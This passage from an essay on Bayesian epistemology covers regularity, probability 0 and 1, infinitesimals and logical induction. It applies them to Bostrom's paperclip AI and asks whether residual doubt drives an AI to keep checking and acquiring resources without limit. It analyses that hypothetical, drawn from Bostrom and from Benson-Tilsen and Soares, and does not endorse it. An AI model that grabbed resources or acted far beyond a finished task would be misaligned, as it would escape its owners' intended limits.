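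The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that an agent's evidence is whatever it knows. On his view, evidence has probability 1 because a known claim is certain to be true given everything the agent knows. This probability measures how well the agent's evidence supports a claim, which may differ from how confident the agent is. If the tray holds 32 good clips and the AI comes to know this by counting them, that fact is part of its evidence and has probability 1. If one clip is bent and the camera missed it, the AI doesn't know that the clips are all good, and at most it knows that the camera reported "pass".

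The AI may be unable to tell these two situations apart. Externalism is the view that evidence can fail to reveal what one's evidence is. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow reports Bernhard Salow's result that externalists who conditionalize can design experiments that are guaranteed to raise their credence in a claim. A simplified version of the tray shows how the expected credence can go up. Suppose that looking at a good tray lets the AI know that it is good, while a bad tray looks exactly the same and gives the AI no information. Starting from 0.9, the AI's credence goes to 1 if the tray is good and stays at 0.9 if it is bad. Its expected credence after looking is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, which breaks the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. Williamson's view is of little use to an engineer here, because a machine that can't check whether it knows can't use "stop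 when you know" as an instruction.

Williamson thinks evidence can lose its probability of 1. In his example, someone sees a red ball and a black ball, puts both in an empty bag, and then draws a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time. Every draw is red. Williamson thinks she should stop being certain that she put a black ball in the bag. If both balls are there, the chance of drawing red every time is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰, but that is still above 0, so conditionalization can't remove her certainty. Williamson therefore revises the updating rule.

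Rescorla defends the standard rule. If the agent is certain that she put a black ball in the bag, she may conclude that it has since fallen out through a hole, and stay certain about what she did. He allows that perhaps she should not have become certain, which seems the better diagnosis. If she had left even a one-in-a-billion chance that she misjudged the ball's colour, ordinary conditionalization would have let the draws overturn her belief.

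### Losing a certainty

In a 2024 paper, Rescorla takes the second way of repairing the theory, arguing that an agent can lose a certainty by conditionalizing on something that had probability 0. The ratio formula gives no answer in such cases, but scientists routinely need one. If the weight of a tray can take any value in a continuous range, almost every exact value has probability 0, yet someone who weighs the tray learns one of them. Andrey Kolmogorov solved this problem in 1933 by defining conditional probabilities for all the possible values together, so that their weighted average gives back the original probabilities.

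The same approach extends the theorem about finite evidence to continuous readings. The likelihood ratio becomes a ratio of probability densities, where a density is the probability per unit near a given value. Suppose each clip weighs 1 gram and the scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 grams. A reading of exactly 32 grams has probability 0 whether there are 32 clips or 31. But its density is about 2,981 times higher if there are 32, so the reading is strong but finite evidence for 32 clips.

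Rescorla applies Kolmogorov's method to John, who reads a medical report and becomes certain that his test for a rare disease was positive. His credence that he has the disease rises to 19/58, or about 0.33. Then he rereads the report and sees that the test was negative. He had given "negative" a credence of 0, so the ratio formula would require dividing by 0. Kolmogorov's conditions alone don't determine his new credence in the disease either, since they are consistent with 1/742, 0.5 and 1. Rescorla therefore adds a version of rigidity, under which John should keep the conditional credences he had before he opened the report. Those give a credence of 1/742.

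The paperclip AI could do the same. If it reads "pass" and becomes certain of that reading, it may later reread the word and find that it is "fail". Its credence that the tray is good should then be 1/12, the credence it originally had in a good tray given a "fail".

This works when the new reading directly replaces the old one. Rescorla acknowledges that his framework does not cover a scientist who correctly becomes certain of a result and then learns that the assistant who reported it is a pathological liar. On his account, evidence that was merely unlikely cannot remove a certainty either. In *Believing the Unbelievable*, Earman is more pessimistic about attempts to handle events of probability 0 and concludes that the proposals he examines "offer only temporary relief".

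### The same evidence, learned in different ways

Yablo objects to rigidity but does not dispute the certainty of the evidence. Conditionalizing on E raises the probability of every more specific possibility within E by the same factor. Yablo thinks this is wrong when the agent also learns something about how E came to be true. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and the agent learns that Al's coin or Betty's coin landed heads. The agent wants to know how likely it is that all three coins landed heads.

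| How the agent learns it | Al's and Betty's both heads | All three heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign says only that it is not the case that neither landed heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| The agent sees one of the two coins land heads, and can't tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The agent sees a head twice, perhaps on the same coin, and thinks each coin 3/4 likely to have been seen | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Conditionalizing on "Al's or Betty's coin landed heads" gives 1/6 in every row. In Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, the agent lists the facts it may have learned from the learning event. For each fact, it takes its old credence in H given that it learned that fact from the event. It then averages these credences, weighting each by its current credence that it learned that fact. The calculation has the same form as Jeffrey's, but the partition concerns what the agent observed, whereas Jeffrey's concerned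 the colour of the cloth. In all three rows, the agent still ends up certain that at least one coin landed heads.

A defender of Bayes can reply that the agent in the second row has learned more than E. It has learned that the coin on the left landed heads, and conditionalizing on that gives 1/4 without any new rule. Yablo anticipates this reply and calls such reconstructions just-so stories, because the full description of what an agent saw may be too complicated for anyone to have assigned it a credence in advance. He has a point about the third row, where the probabilities depend on how alike two glimpses looked, but the reply seems to succeed in the second row.

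The example mainly shows that an AI that keeps a log can lose evidence by summarizing it. Suppose two independent cameras, each with the error rates used so far, inspect the tray. The message "at least one camera passed it" has a likelihood ratio of about 50, while a "pass" from a particular camera has a ratio of 99. An AI that saw one camera's "pass" but stored only the vaguer message would cut its likelihood ratio roughly in half.

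### The register and the tray

The paperclip AI stores the camera's report in a register, a small piece of computer memory. It may be certain that the register reads "pass" and still doubt that there are 32 good paperclips, because something else could have produced that reading. The camera may have missed a bent clip, or a fault may have changed the contents of the register. The AI's record of looking at this tray may actually come from an earlier batch. Someone may have put a photograph of a good tray in front of the lens. If the AI gives any of these a positive probability when the tray is bad, the likelihood ratio is finite and some doubt remains. An AI whose only goal was for the register to read "pass" would have no such doubt about whether it had succeeded.

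The AI can also be unsure of the reading. Suppose the connection to the register is noisy, and the AI is only 98% confident that the word is "pass". Jeffrey's rule gives a credence in the tray of 0.98 × 891/892 + 0.02 × 1/12, or about 0.981. The doubt about the tray is about 1 in 51, compared with 1 in 892 for an AI that is certain of the reading. Almost all of the doubt comes from the 2% chance that the word was "fail".

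If the AI treated the camera's report as fact, it would be certain about every tray that passed. The camera would be no more accurate, so the AI would be wrong about one in 892 of those trays.

So the theorem preserves the AI's doubt only if its model allows for error. A designer can rule out an error just by leaving it out of the model, without explicitly setting its probability to zero. If the model leaves out the 1 in 10,000 chance that the camera is stuck, the AI's doubt after ten passes is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁰, when it should be about 1 in 81,000. As the theorem requires, the AI is still not certain, but its doubt is about ten quadrillion times too small.

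## Whether any belief should have probability 0 or 1

So far, the AI has started with some doubt about the tray. An agent that starts with a credence of 0 or 1 never changes it, so an engineer could remove the doubt by programming the AI to be certain that its batches are right. That AI would see no value in looking through the camera and would stop at once. It would deliver a bad tray 1 time in 10, whereas the AI that looked once and replaced failed batches delivered one about 1 time in 85.

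Certainty about the tray is clearly a mistake, but it is less clear that every credence of 0 or 1 is. The usual arguments against such credences are much stronger for claims like the one about the tray than for claims about arithmetic or infinite sequences of coin tosses.

### Cromwell's rule

Dennis Lindley named his rule against priors of 0 and 1 after Oliver Cromwell. According to *Cromwell's Law*, a page on the Cambridge statistics website Understanding Uncertainty, the name comes from Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

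Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose someone gives this a credence of one in a million, and astronauts then return with samples that are a billion times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds rise to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the claim. If she had started at 0, she would still be at 0, because multiplying zero by a billion gives zero. Keeping the small credence does almost no harm if the moon is rock, and without it no evidence could ever correct her.

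A related reason is that credences should reflect evidence. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang describes, without endorsing, the idea that stronger evidence deserves a higher credence and only incontrovertible evidence deserves a credence of 1. On this view, nine good batches out of ten are far too weak as evidence to justify a credence of 1.

### The betting argument

In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny each published a stricter version of the Dutch book argument. The ordinary version rules out credences that lead an agent to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Theirs also rules out credences that lead it to accept bets it might lose and cannot win. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Shimony called his requirement coherence, Kemeny called it strict fairness, and later writers settled on "strict coherence".

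An AI with a credence of 1 that the tray is good breaks the requirement. It regards $1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the tray is good, so it would break even if the tray is good and lose $1 if the tray is bad. With a credence of 0.999, it would pay at most 99.9 cents, so it would gain at least a tenth of a cent if the tray is good.

Easwaran (2014) replies in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that the argument depends only on what the agent does at exactly its fair price, which is its credence times the stakes. He proposes a weaker rule, on which an agent should want to buy at any price below the fair price and sell at any price above it. The rule doesn't cover the fair price itself, so the AI may refuse a bet at that price that it could lose money on but not gain from. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works under this rule. The incoherent AI described earlier paid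 90 cents and 20 cents for two tickets that together return $1. Under the weaker rule, it would still want to buy them at 89 and 19 cents, and it would lose 8 cents whatever happened.

Easwaran's reply works, but it saves the AI from only one bet. An AI that is certain of the tray will still pay 99.9999 cents for the ticket, and if one tray in ten is bad, it will soon run out of money. The same is true of an AI with an unjustified credence of 0.9999999. Both lose money because their credence is much too high for the evidence, and whether it is exactly 1 makes little difference to the losses.

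Easwaran makes a similar point about a more dramatic bet from Timothy Williamson. An agent with a credence of 1 in a claim should apparently accept a penny for agreeing to be tortured if the claim is false. Nobody sane would agree to this, but few people with a credence very slightly below 1 would agree either. So if the example counts against a credence of 1, it also counts against credences just below 1.

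### Which possibilities must stay open

The betting argument and Cromwell's rule support regularity, but Tang points out that its defenders have meant quite different things by calling a claim "possible".

Shimony took "possible" to mean logically possible. On that reading, regularity forbids an agent to be certain that it exists, since no law of logic guarantees that it does, or to be certain that it is having an experience of blackness while it is having one. This seems too strict. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker took "possible" to mean compatible with what the agent knows, which seems too lenient. If someone knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, then a strike in that year is not possible in Stalnaker's sense, and she may give it a credence of 0. Yet geologists could find evidence of such a strike next year, and the defenders of regularity wanted people to keep an open mind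 about this sort of claim.

The AI should assign a nonzero probability to every way the tray might be bad, including ways it has so far had no reason to suspect, but it doesn't need to assign one to its own nonexistence.

### Removing 0 and 1 from the scale

Lindley made an exception for logic, but *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, proposes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities, even in logic.

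Yudkowsky points out that the usual probability scale can mislead about how far apart two credences are. On that scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 are closer together than 0.502 and 0.503. He prefers to measure log-odds in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds), which puts the first pair 10 decibels apart and the second about 0.02. He considers this the natural spacing because the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence that would take an agent from one to the other. On this scale, certainty is infinitely far away. Infinity is not a real number, and he proposes to treat 0 and 1 similarly, as symbols that describe how probabilities behave at the extremes rather than as probabilities themselves.

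The standard objection is that the probability axioms require both numbers. If the AI has a credence of 0.9 that the tray is good and 0.1 that it is not, the addition rule requires its credence in "the tray is good or it is not" to be the sum, which is 1. The same rule requires a credence of 0 in "the tray is good and it is not."

Yudkowsky admits that without probabilities of 0 and 1, theorists would have to derive many results again, because they could no longer assume that the probabilities of all the cases add up to 1. He also doubts that anyone's list of cases is ever complete, since a die could land on its edge, or a meteor could hit it. But adding a catch-all case, "or something else happens", completes the list and brings the total back to 1. Yudkowsky considers this move and says he would prefer a theory without it, but his essay doesn't provide one.

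The change of scale to log-odds also doesn't show that it is wrong to give a belief probability 1 from the start. It shows only that an agent starting below 1 would need infinitely strong evidence to get there. Similarly, the logarithm of a bank balance falls without limit as the balance approaches zero, yet a balance can be zero.

*Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an article on the reference site Arbital, applies the ban only to empirical claims and mentions that some people argue for extending it to logical facts. The objection from the axioms doesn't apply to this narrower ban, because "The tray is good or it is not" is not an empirical claim. The ban is hard to fault as advice to a programmer, who would follow it by keeping 0 and 1 out of the AI's prior for anything that an observation might bear on.

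### Infinitely many cases

Even the modest version fails as a requirement on every rational agent, though. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, because the first n tosses must all land heads. The only non-negative real number that satisfies all these limits is 0. The same reasoning applies to every other exact sequence of heads and tails, so whichever sequence comes up will have had probability 0.

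An agent whose credences are real numbers must give probability 0 to nearly all infinite sequences of heads and tails, whether or not it believes the coin is fair. At most one sequence can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on, so all the sequences with positive probability fit in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list, even an endless one, contains every infinite sequence of heads and tails.

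A fair lottery with one ticket for each natural number raises a different problem. Every ticket has the same chance of winning, and that chance can't be positive, because enough tickets would then have a total probability above 1. If it were one in a million, for example, a million and one tickets would be enough. So each ticket has probability 0. But the probability that some ticket wins is 1, and infinitely many zeros add up to 0. As *Fair infinite lotteries, qualitative probability, and regularity* points out, any such lottery violates countable additivity, the rule for infinite lists of cases that Doob's theorem relied on.

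This violation leads to odd beliefs. Suppose an agent considers two independent lotteries of this kind and wonders whether the second winning number is larger than the first. If it learns that the first number is 7, it will have credence 1 that the second is larger, because only seven tickets have numbers that are not larger, and each has probability 0. The same reasoning applies to any first number, so the agent can predict, before learning anything, that learning the first number will raise its credence to 1. By the same argument, it can predict that learning the second number instead will lower its credence to 0. No current credence can match both predictions, so the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior fails. Philosophers call this failure nonconglomerability.

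Unequal chances solve the problem here, though they don't with the coin. An agent can give the tickets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. But it then has to believe that low numbers are more likely to win, which it shouldn't if it has strong reason to think the lottery is fair.

### Probability 1 and certainty

A fair coin tossed forever has probability 1 of landing tails at least once. Nobody should be strictly certain that it will, because it could land heads every time. A credence of 1 is therefore not the same as certainty, and a list of an agent's credences does not fully describe what it believes.

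Easwaran adds the missing part, which is the set of possibilities the agent has not ruled out. The agent is certain of a claim if it is true in all those possibilities. The agent has credence 1 in the claim if the possibilities where it is false together have probability 0. For the coin, the only such possibility is the sequence of all heads. The agent has not ruled it out, so it has credence 1 without being certain.

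Hájek distinguishes between having a credence of 0 in something you recognise as possible and having no credence in it at all. He argues that a rational agent may violate regularity in either way. Standard probability theory leaves gaps of the second kind for some very irregular sets of points on a dartboard, which have no defined area and so get no probability.

The larger description also lets the agent be more confident in a possible event than in an impossible one when both have a credence of 0. Easwaran suggests two ways to compare such events. The first is to rank one event as more likely than another if it has a higher probability or if it includes every case of the other and some more. "All heads from the second toss onwards" is then more likely than "all heads from the first toss onwards", since it also includes the case where the first toss is tails. The second is to compare the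 agent's credences in the two events conditional on at least one of them happening.

None of this justifies the AI in having a credence of 1 that the tray is good. In the coin example, the agent has to assign zeros because it is dividing a total probability of 1 among too many cases for each to get a positive share. "The tray is bad" is a single case that is true of one batch in ten, so the agent has no need to give it a probability of 0.

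### Infinitesimal probabilities

In 1980, David Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms each tried to preserve regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to extend the real numbers to a larger system, the hyperreals, that contains infinitesimals. If an infinite run of heads has an infinitesimal probability, it is less likely than any finite run of heads but more likely than a contradiction.

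In 2007 Williamson published a short argument that this doesn't work, which Easwaran sets out with two fair coins. Someone tosses the first coin every second for ever, and starts to toss the second coin in the same way one second later. Consider three events:

- A₁: the first coin always lands heads.
- A₂: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
- B: the second coin always lands heads.

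A₁ and B should be equally likely, since each is an endless run of heads from the start, and it shouldn't matter when the run begins. B and A₂ should be equally likely too, because they involve matching tosses at the same moments. But A₁ requires everything that A₂ requires and one more head, so its probability is half that of A₂. Put together, these give

P(A₁) = ½ × P(A₂) = ½ × P(B) = ½ × P(A₁)

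and the only number equal to half of itself is 0. The hyperreals obey the same arithmetic, so an infinitesimal is no way out.

A defender of infinitesimals has to reject one of the two equalities. Ruth Weintraub rejects the first and holds that B is more likely than A₁. Colin Howson and others have raised technical objections, including that the events are not as alike as Williamson thought. *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (Parker, 2018) argues that these objections fail.

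Matthew Parker's *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* also gives an example that avoids infinite series of tosses. It starts with a spoke drawn from the centre of a dartboard to its edge. A second spoke is one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, a third is one radian beyond that, and so on for ever. A full turn is 2π radians, and π is irrational, so no spoke lands on an earlier one. Rotating the whole set of spokes, R, by one radian moves each spoke to the position of the next, so the result is R without its first spoke.

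A dart could land on that first spoke, so by regularity the spoke has positive probability, infinitesimal or not. R must therefore be more likely than the rotated set, although the two differ only by a turn of the board. So nobody who accepts regularity can be indifferent to how the board is turned, even if they know nothing about the board or the thrower. Standard probability theory avoids this problem by giving both sets probability 0. A defender of regularity may answer that R really does contain more points, but that answer is not available in Parker's further examples, where the set and its moved copy don't overlap at all.

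Easwaran's main objection is that no physical fact could make one infinitesimal rather than another an agent's credence that a coin will always land heads. Proofs that the hyperreals exist rely on a principle like the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain infinite selections exist without giving a rule for making them. Nobody can exhibit a particular system of hyperreals the way one can exhibit the fractions. The argument assumes that real numbers can describe the physical world completely, and that an agent's credences depend on the physical facts in a way that ordinary set theory can capture without the axiom of choice.

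He doesn't claim to have refuted regularity, and the objection applies only to Robinson's system. A programmer who wanted an AI to keep remote possibilities open could use lexicographic probability, a much simpler system that Easwaran describes in an appendix. The AI stores a sequence of ordinary probability functions and uses the first for its credences. When it learns something, it deletes any function that gave what it learned a probability of 0 and conditionalizes the others. The later functions are there so that the AI can update on events to which the first gave a probability of 0.

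Easwaran's own way of keeping real-valued credences also faces difficulties. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to Easwaran's, Hájek's and Bruno de Finetti's proposals for ranking events with a credence of 0. These proposals correctly rank possible events above impossible ones, but get another comparison wrong.

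Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that four claims cannot all be true. The first is that rational credences are real numbers. The second is that set relations between events and inequalities between credences, including conditional credences, determine which of two events a rational agent is more confident in. The third is that an agent with a higher conditional credence in one of two events is more confident in that event. The fourth is that some rational agent ranks the events in the lottery over the natural numbers by confidence in one specific way, and some rational agent ranks them in a second specific way. Various authors have defended the first three claims, and Thong considers the fourth at least plausible.

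So every current account of events that are possible but less likely than 1/n for every positive integer n has drawbacks. Someone building a paperclip machine doesn't need to resolve this problem, because no fault in a camera or a wire cutter is that unlikely.

### Arithmetic

Lindley's exception for logic matters more to a machine. An ideal Bayesian agent is certain of every mathematical truth before seeing any evidence, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. The theorem about finite evidence does not apply to these beliefs, because their probabilities start at 1 rather than between 0 and 1.

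No real computer is like that. A machine told to calculate pi to ten decimal places has to compute the tenth digit to find out what it is, and afterwards its only evidence is its own output. As with the tray, it will always assign some probability to the stored digits being wrong.

Should such a machine also doubt that the tenth digit is 5? In *Infinite Certainty* (2008), a companion to his essay on 0 and 1, Yudkowsky argues that people should have doubts even about arithmetic. To be 99.99% confident that 53 is prime is to claim that one could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about roughly one of them. He doubts that anyone could do this, since people misread, make mistakes and get tired. A credence of exactly 1 would mean claiming that one could make such statements forever without being wrong.

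Yudkowsky separates this from doubt about whether mathematical truths hold everywhere. Even if nothing in the history of the universe has ever travelled faster than light, a physicist isn't entitled to unlimited confidence in the speed limit. Similarly, 53 can be prime without exception even though a person who says so sometimes makes mistakes about primes.

His test measures how reliable a reasoner is, and the result depends on which statements count as equally secure. A reasoner would be right more often about statements like "2 + 2 = 4" than about statements like "53 is prime". But his point seems right for any reasoner that has to work things out. If it can learn the tenth digit only by calculating it, it can't be certain of the digit unless it is certain of the calculation.

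It is harder to say how a machine should hold such doubts. Easwaran allows that an agent's set of open possibilities may include some that are in fact contradictory. The machine could therefore start with ten possibilities for the digit and give each a credence of 1/10, although nine of them are mathematically impossible. A bookmaker who had already calculated the digit could take money from the machine without risk. The machine couldn't have foreseen this loss without calculating the digit too.

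### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners in this position. Each day, a program publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a mathematical language, and other programs trade at these prices. A price of 0.6 means that a contract worth $1 if the sentence is true costs 60 cents. The pricing program meets the standard, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use.

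"Logical Induction" proves that the price of each sentence converges to a limit, and that these limits obey the rules of probability. The limit is 1 if the axioms prove the sentence, 0 if they refute it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if they do neither. If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, the market eventually prices each new theorem near 1 by the day it is listed, even if its proof takes far longer to find. For digits of pi too remote to calculate in time, the market eventually prices each possible value at about 10 cents, as long as no fast method can predict the digits better.

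These guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days can't stop it from being a logical inductor, as long as a program can still compute the prices. So a market could price "2 + 2 = 5" at 99 cents for its first million days, then switch to sensible prices, and still meet the standard. No program can compute, for every sentence, a date after which the price will be close to its limit. If one could, another program could use it to construct a complete and consistent set of answers to all questions of arithmetic, which the results that followed Gödel's incompleteness theorem show is impossible.

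The theory therefore doesn't specify how much doubt a machine should have after calculating pi for an hour. To work that out, the machine has to know how often its calculations go wrong.

### Repeating a calculation

Suppose the calculation gives wrong digits once in 10¹² runs. After one run, the machine assigns a probability of 1 in 10¹² to the stored digits being wrong. If it runs the program again and gets the same digits, what probability of error should it assign now?

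If the runs fail independently, both are wrong with probability 10⁻²⁴. This overstates the probability that an answer is wrong when both runs agree on it, because it assumes that two wrong runs always agree. If a failed run produces ten random digits, two failed runs match about once in 10¹⁰ times, and that probability falls to around 10⁻³⁴.

Now keep the pessimistic assumption, and suppose that a share s of the errors come from a cause that affects every run, such as a bug in the program. The doubt after n matching runs is approximately

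s × 10⁻¹² + ((1 − s) × 10⁻¹²)ⁿ

The second term practically vanishes after two runs, but the first never changes.

| Share of errors common to all runs | Doubt after 1 run | After 2 runs | After 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻³⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Half | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |

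If even one error in a hundred is common to all runs, the second run reduces the doubt a hundredfold, but the third reduces it very little further. A similar limit applies to the camera that might be stuck.

Computers do have faults of this kind. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. It gave the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the division on the same chip would not have revealed the error.

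The machine would do better to calculate pi with a different formula, on a different make of processor, using a program written by someone else. William Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi in 1873, all calculated by hand. In the 1940s, D. F. Ferguson used another formula and found an error at the 528th place. A second method reduces the share of errors common to both calculations, but not to zero. Some component still has to compare the two results and record whether they match, and if it is faulty, it can report a false match.

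## From remaining doubt to endless checking

The AI therefore still has some doubt about whether it has counted paperclips or calculated digits of pi correctly. Bostrom's argument that it would keep checking starts from this doubt, but it also depends on three more premises, which are harder to establish.

### Bostrom's argument

In Bostrom's footnote about the 32 paperclips, the AI can correct any mistake its repeated tests find. The tests need equipment, so even an AI with a very small goal could have a reason to keep acquiring resources.

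Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the same reasoning to an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips. The example illustrates what he calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some harmless-looking goal. In a passage quoted in John Danaher's summary for the IEET, Bostrom writes that a "sensible Bayesian agent" would never give a probability of exactly zero to the hypothesis that it has not yet achieved its goal, since it has only uncertain perceptual evidence. It should therefore keep making paperclips to reduce the perhaps astronomically small chance that it has fallen short. It might also build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed.

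Put together, the two versions have these premises:

1. The AI's credence that it has achieved its goal is below 1.
2. Some action open to the AI would make failure less likely.
3. The AI takes whatever action has the highest expected utility.
4. That action costs the AI nothing that it values.

If all four are true, the AI acts when it could have stopped, and it keeps acting for as long as they remain true. We can call this over-verification, which means repeatedly checking a finished task because each check still has positive expected value.

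The theorem about finite evidence supports the first premise, at least for goals like a good tray, which the AI can only observe through fallible instruments. It doesn't support the other three. The book passage draws its conclusion directly from the first premise with the word "therefore", and gives the conditions about drawbacks and alternatives only in the footnote. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of the argument. He writes that Bostrom considers so many remote possibilities that it is hard to say which to take seriously.

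### What a check is worth

The second premise is less obvious than it looks, because looking does not by itself make success more likely. People check things to become surer of them, but the AI's expected credence after a look is the same as its credence before it. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gets this slightly wrong. It summarises the argument with an AI that has made ten paperclips, for which "it is always more valuable to try to become more certain" than to stop. An AI whose only goal is ten paperclips places no value on being certain, so it values a check only for the mistakes the check might let it correct.

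Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which Bostrom defines in another footnote. It is the expected value of the agent's best decisions with the information, minus the expected value of its best decisions without it. For a single check,

value of the check = Σ P(result) × (expected utility of the best action given that result) − (expected utility of the best action without checking)

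where the sum runs over the possible results. When the AI first looked through its camera, the first term was 0.9882 and the second 0.9, so the look was worth 0.0882.

A check that uses no resources can't have negative value, because the AI could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. Bostrom adds that this model is idealised, because it assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see into its mind. An AI whose rivals could read its thoughts might be better off not knowing some things.

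The value of another look can reach zero while the AI is still in doubt. Suppose the AI has seen one "pass", so its credence that the tray is right is 891/892. Suppose also that any replacement batch would have to go out uninspected, with a 0.9 chance of being right. A "fail" on the second look would return the AI's credence in the tray to 0.9, the same as for a replacement. Replacing the tray would then gain nothing, so the second look by itself is worth nothing.

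An AI that plans more looks ahead can find a reason to keep looking. It could look a second time and, if it sees a "fail", look a third time. Two fails after a pass would lower its credence in the tray to 1/12, and a new batch would clearly be better. This plan raises the chance of success from about 0.99888 to 0.99986. If errors are independent, some plan for further looks always has positive value, although with each additional pass the AI needs a longer run of fails to change its mind.

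With the camera that may be stuck, however, another look has almost no value after ten passes, because nearly all of the AI's remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the tray is bad and the camera is stuck. To reduce this doubt, the AI needs a new instrument, so a reason to check can become a reason to acquire resources.

Some goals let the AI make up for mistakes without finding them. If the order is for at least 32 good clips, the AI can add spares. Suppose each clip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A tray of 32 falls short about 1 time in 313. A tray of 33 falls short only if at least two clips are faulty, which happens about 1 time in 190,000. For a tray of 34, it's about 1 time in 170 million. Each spare makes a shortfall less likely, which is why the AI in *Superintelligence* keeps making paperclips. If the order were for exactly 32, adding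 a clip would ruin a good tray. Spares also don't help when all the clips share a fault, such as being made from the wrong wire.

### When another round pays

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Call a check and any repair that follows it a round, and count success as worth 1 and failure as worth 0. Let

- e be the AI's doubt before the round,
- d the chance that the check detects a fault if there is one,
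- r the chance that the AI then repairs it,
- h the chance that the round spoils a good result,
- c the cost of the round to the AI, on the same scale as success.

Before the round, the chance of success is 1 − e. Afterwards it is (1 − e)(1 − h) + e·d·r, because the AI can succeed either by having a good result and not spoiling it or by having a bad one and repairing it. The round pays if the difference is greater than its cost:

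e·d·r − (1 − e)·h > c

The first look through the camera fits this formula. The doubt was 0.1, the camera caught 99% of bad trays, and a new batch was right 90% of the time, so e·d·r was 0.0891. The camera failed 1 good tray in 100, and the AI replaced it with a batch that was bad 1 time in 10, so h was 0.001 and the expected damage was 0.0009. The difference is 0.0882, as before.

Suppose e is 0.01 and d × r is 0.9 in every round. On average, each round that does no damage cuts the doubt to a tenth of what it was. This is generous to the AI, since it assumes each new check is as good at finding the remaining faults as the last one was.

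| Cost of a round (c) | Chance of spoiling a good result (h) | Rounds before the AI stops | Average doubt at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | It never stops | Falls towards 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 7 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0 | 10 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0 | 28 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶, and no later round can repair the damage | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶, and later rounds can repair the damage | It never stops | Falls towards 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

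With a penalty of 10⁻⁹ per round, the AI runs the seventh round because it reduces a doubt of 10⁻⁸ by 9 × 10⁻⁹. The eighth would reduce the doubt by only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the penalty, so the AI stops. Making the penalty a thousand times smaller adds only three more rounds.

A cost of 10⁻⁹ is very low. If the owner values a good batch at $1, it is a ten-millionth of a cent, or about one-fortieth of the price of a joule of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An AI that used one joule per round and priced that energy as its owner does would stop after six rounds.

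The last two rows concern an AI that sometimes bends a clip while handling it. If no later check can detect the bend, the AI stops after four rounds even when checking has no cost, because a fifth would do slightly more harm than good. If later checks can catch new bends as easily as old ones, each round fixes some of the damage from earlier rounds. The doubt then keeps falling towards about 1.1 in a million without reaching it, so an AI with no checking cost never stops. With a cost of 10⁻⁹, it again stops after seven rounds.

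So the AI can be in doubt and still have good reason to stop. In every row where it stops, its doubt is above zero, as the theorem requires. An AI with a cost of 10⁻³⁰ stops after 28 rounds.

### Why certainty would not make it stop

Suppose the AI somehow became certain that the tray is good, so that e is 0. If c and h are also 0, both sides of the inequality are 0, and another round of checking brings no gain or loss. The AI is then indifferent between stopping and checking again. It is also indifferent between stopping and covering the Moon with solar panels, as long as the panels don't affect the tray.

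*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes this more precise with a formal model of an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions can use or produce resources. Its utility depends on the final state of the regions, and it is indifferent to a region if no state of that region would change its utility. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and yields some more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

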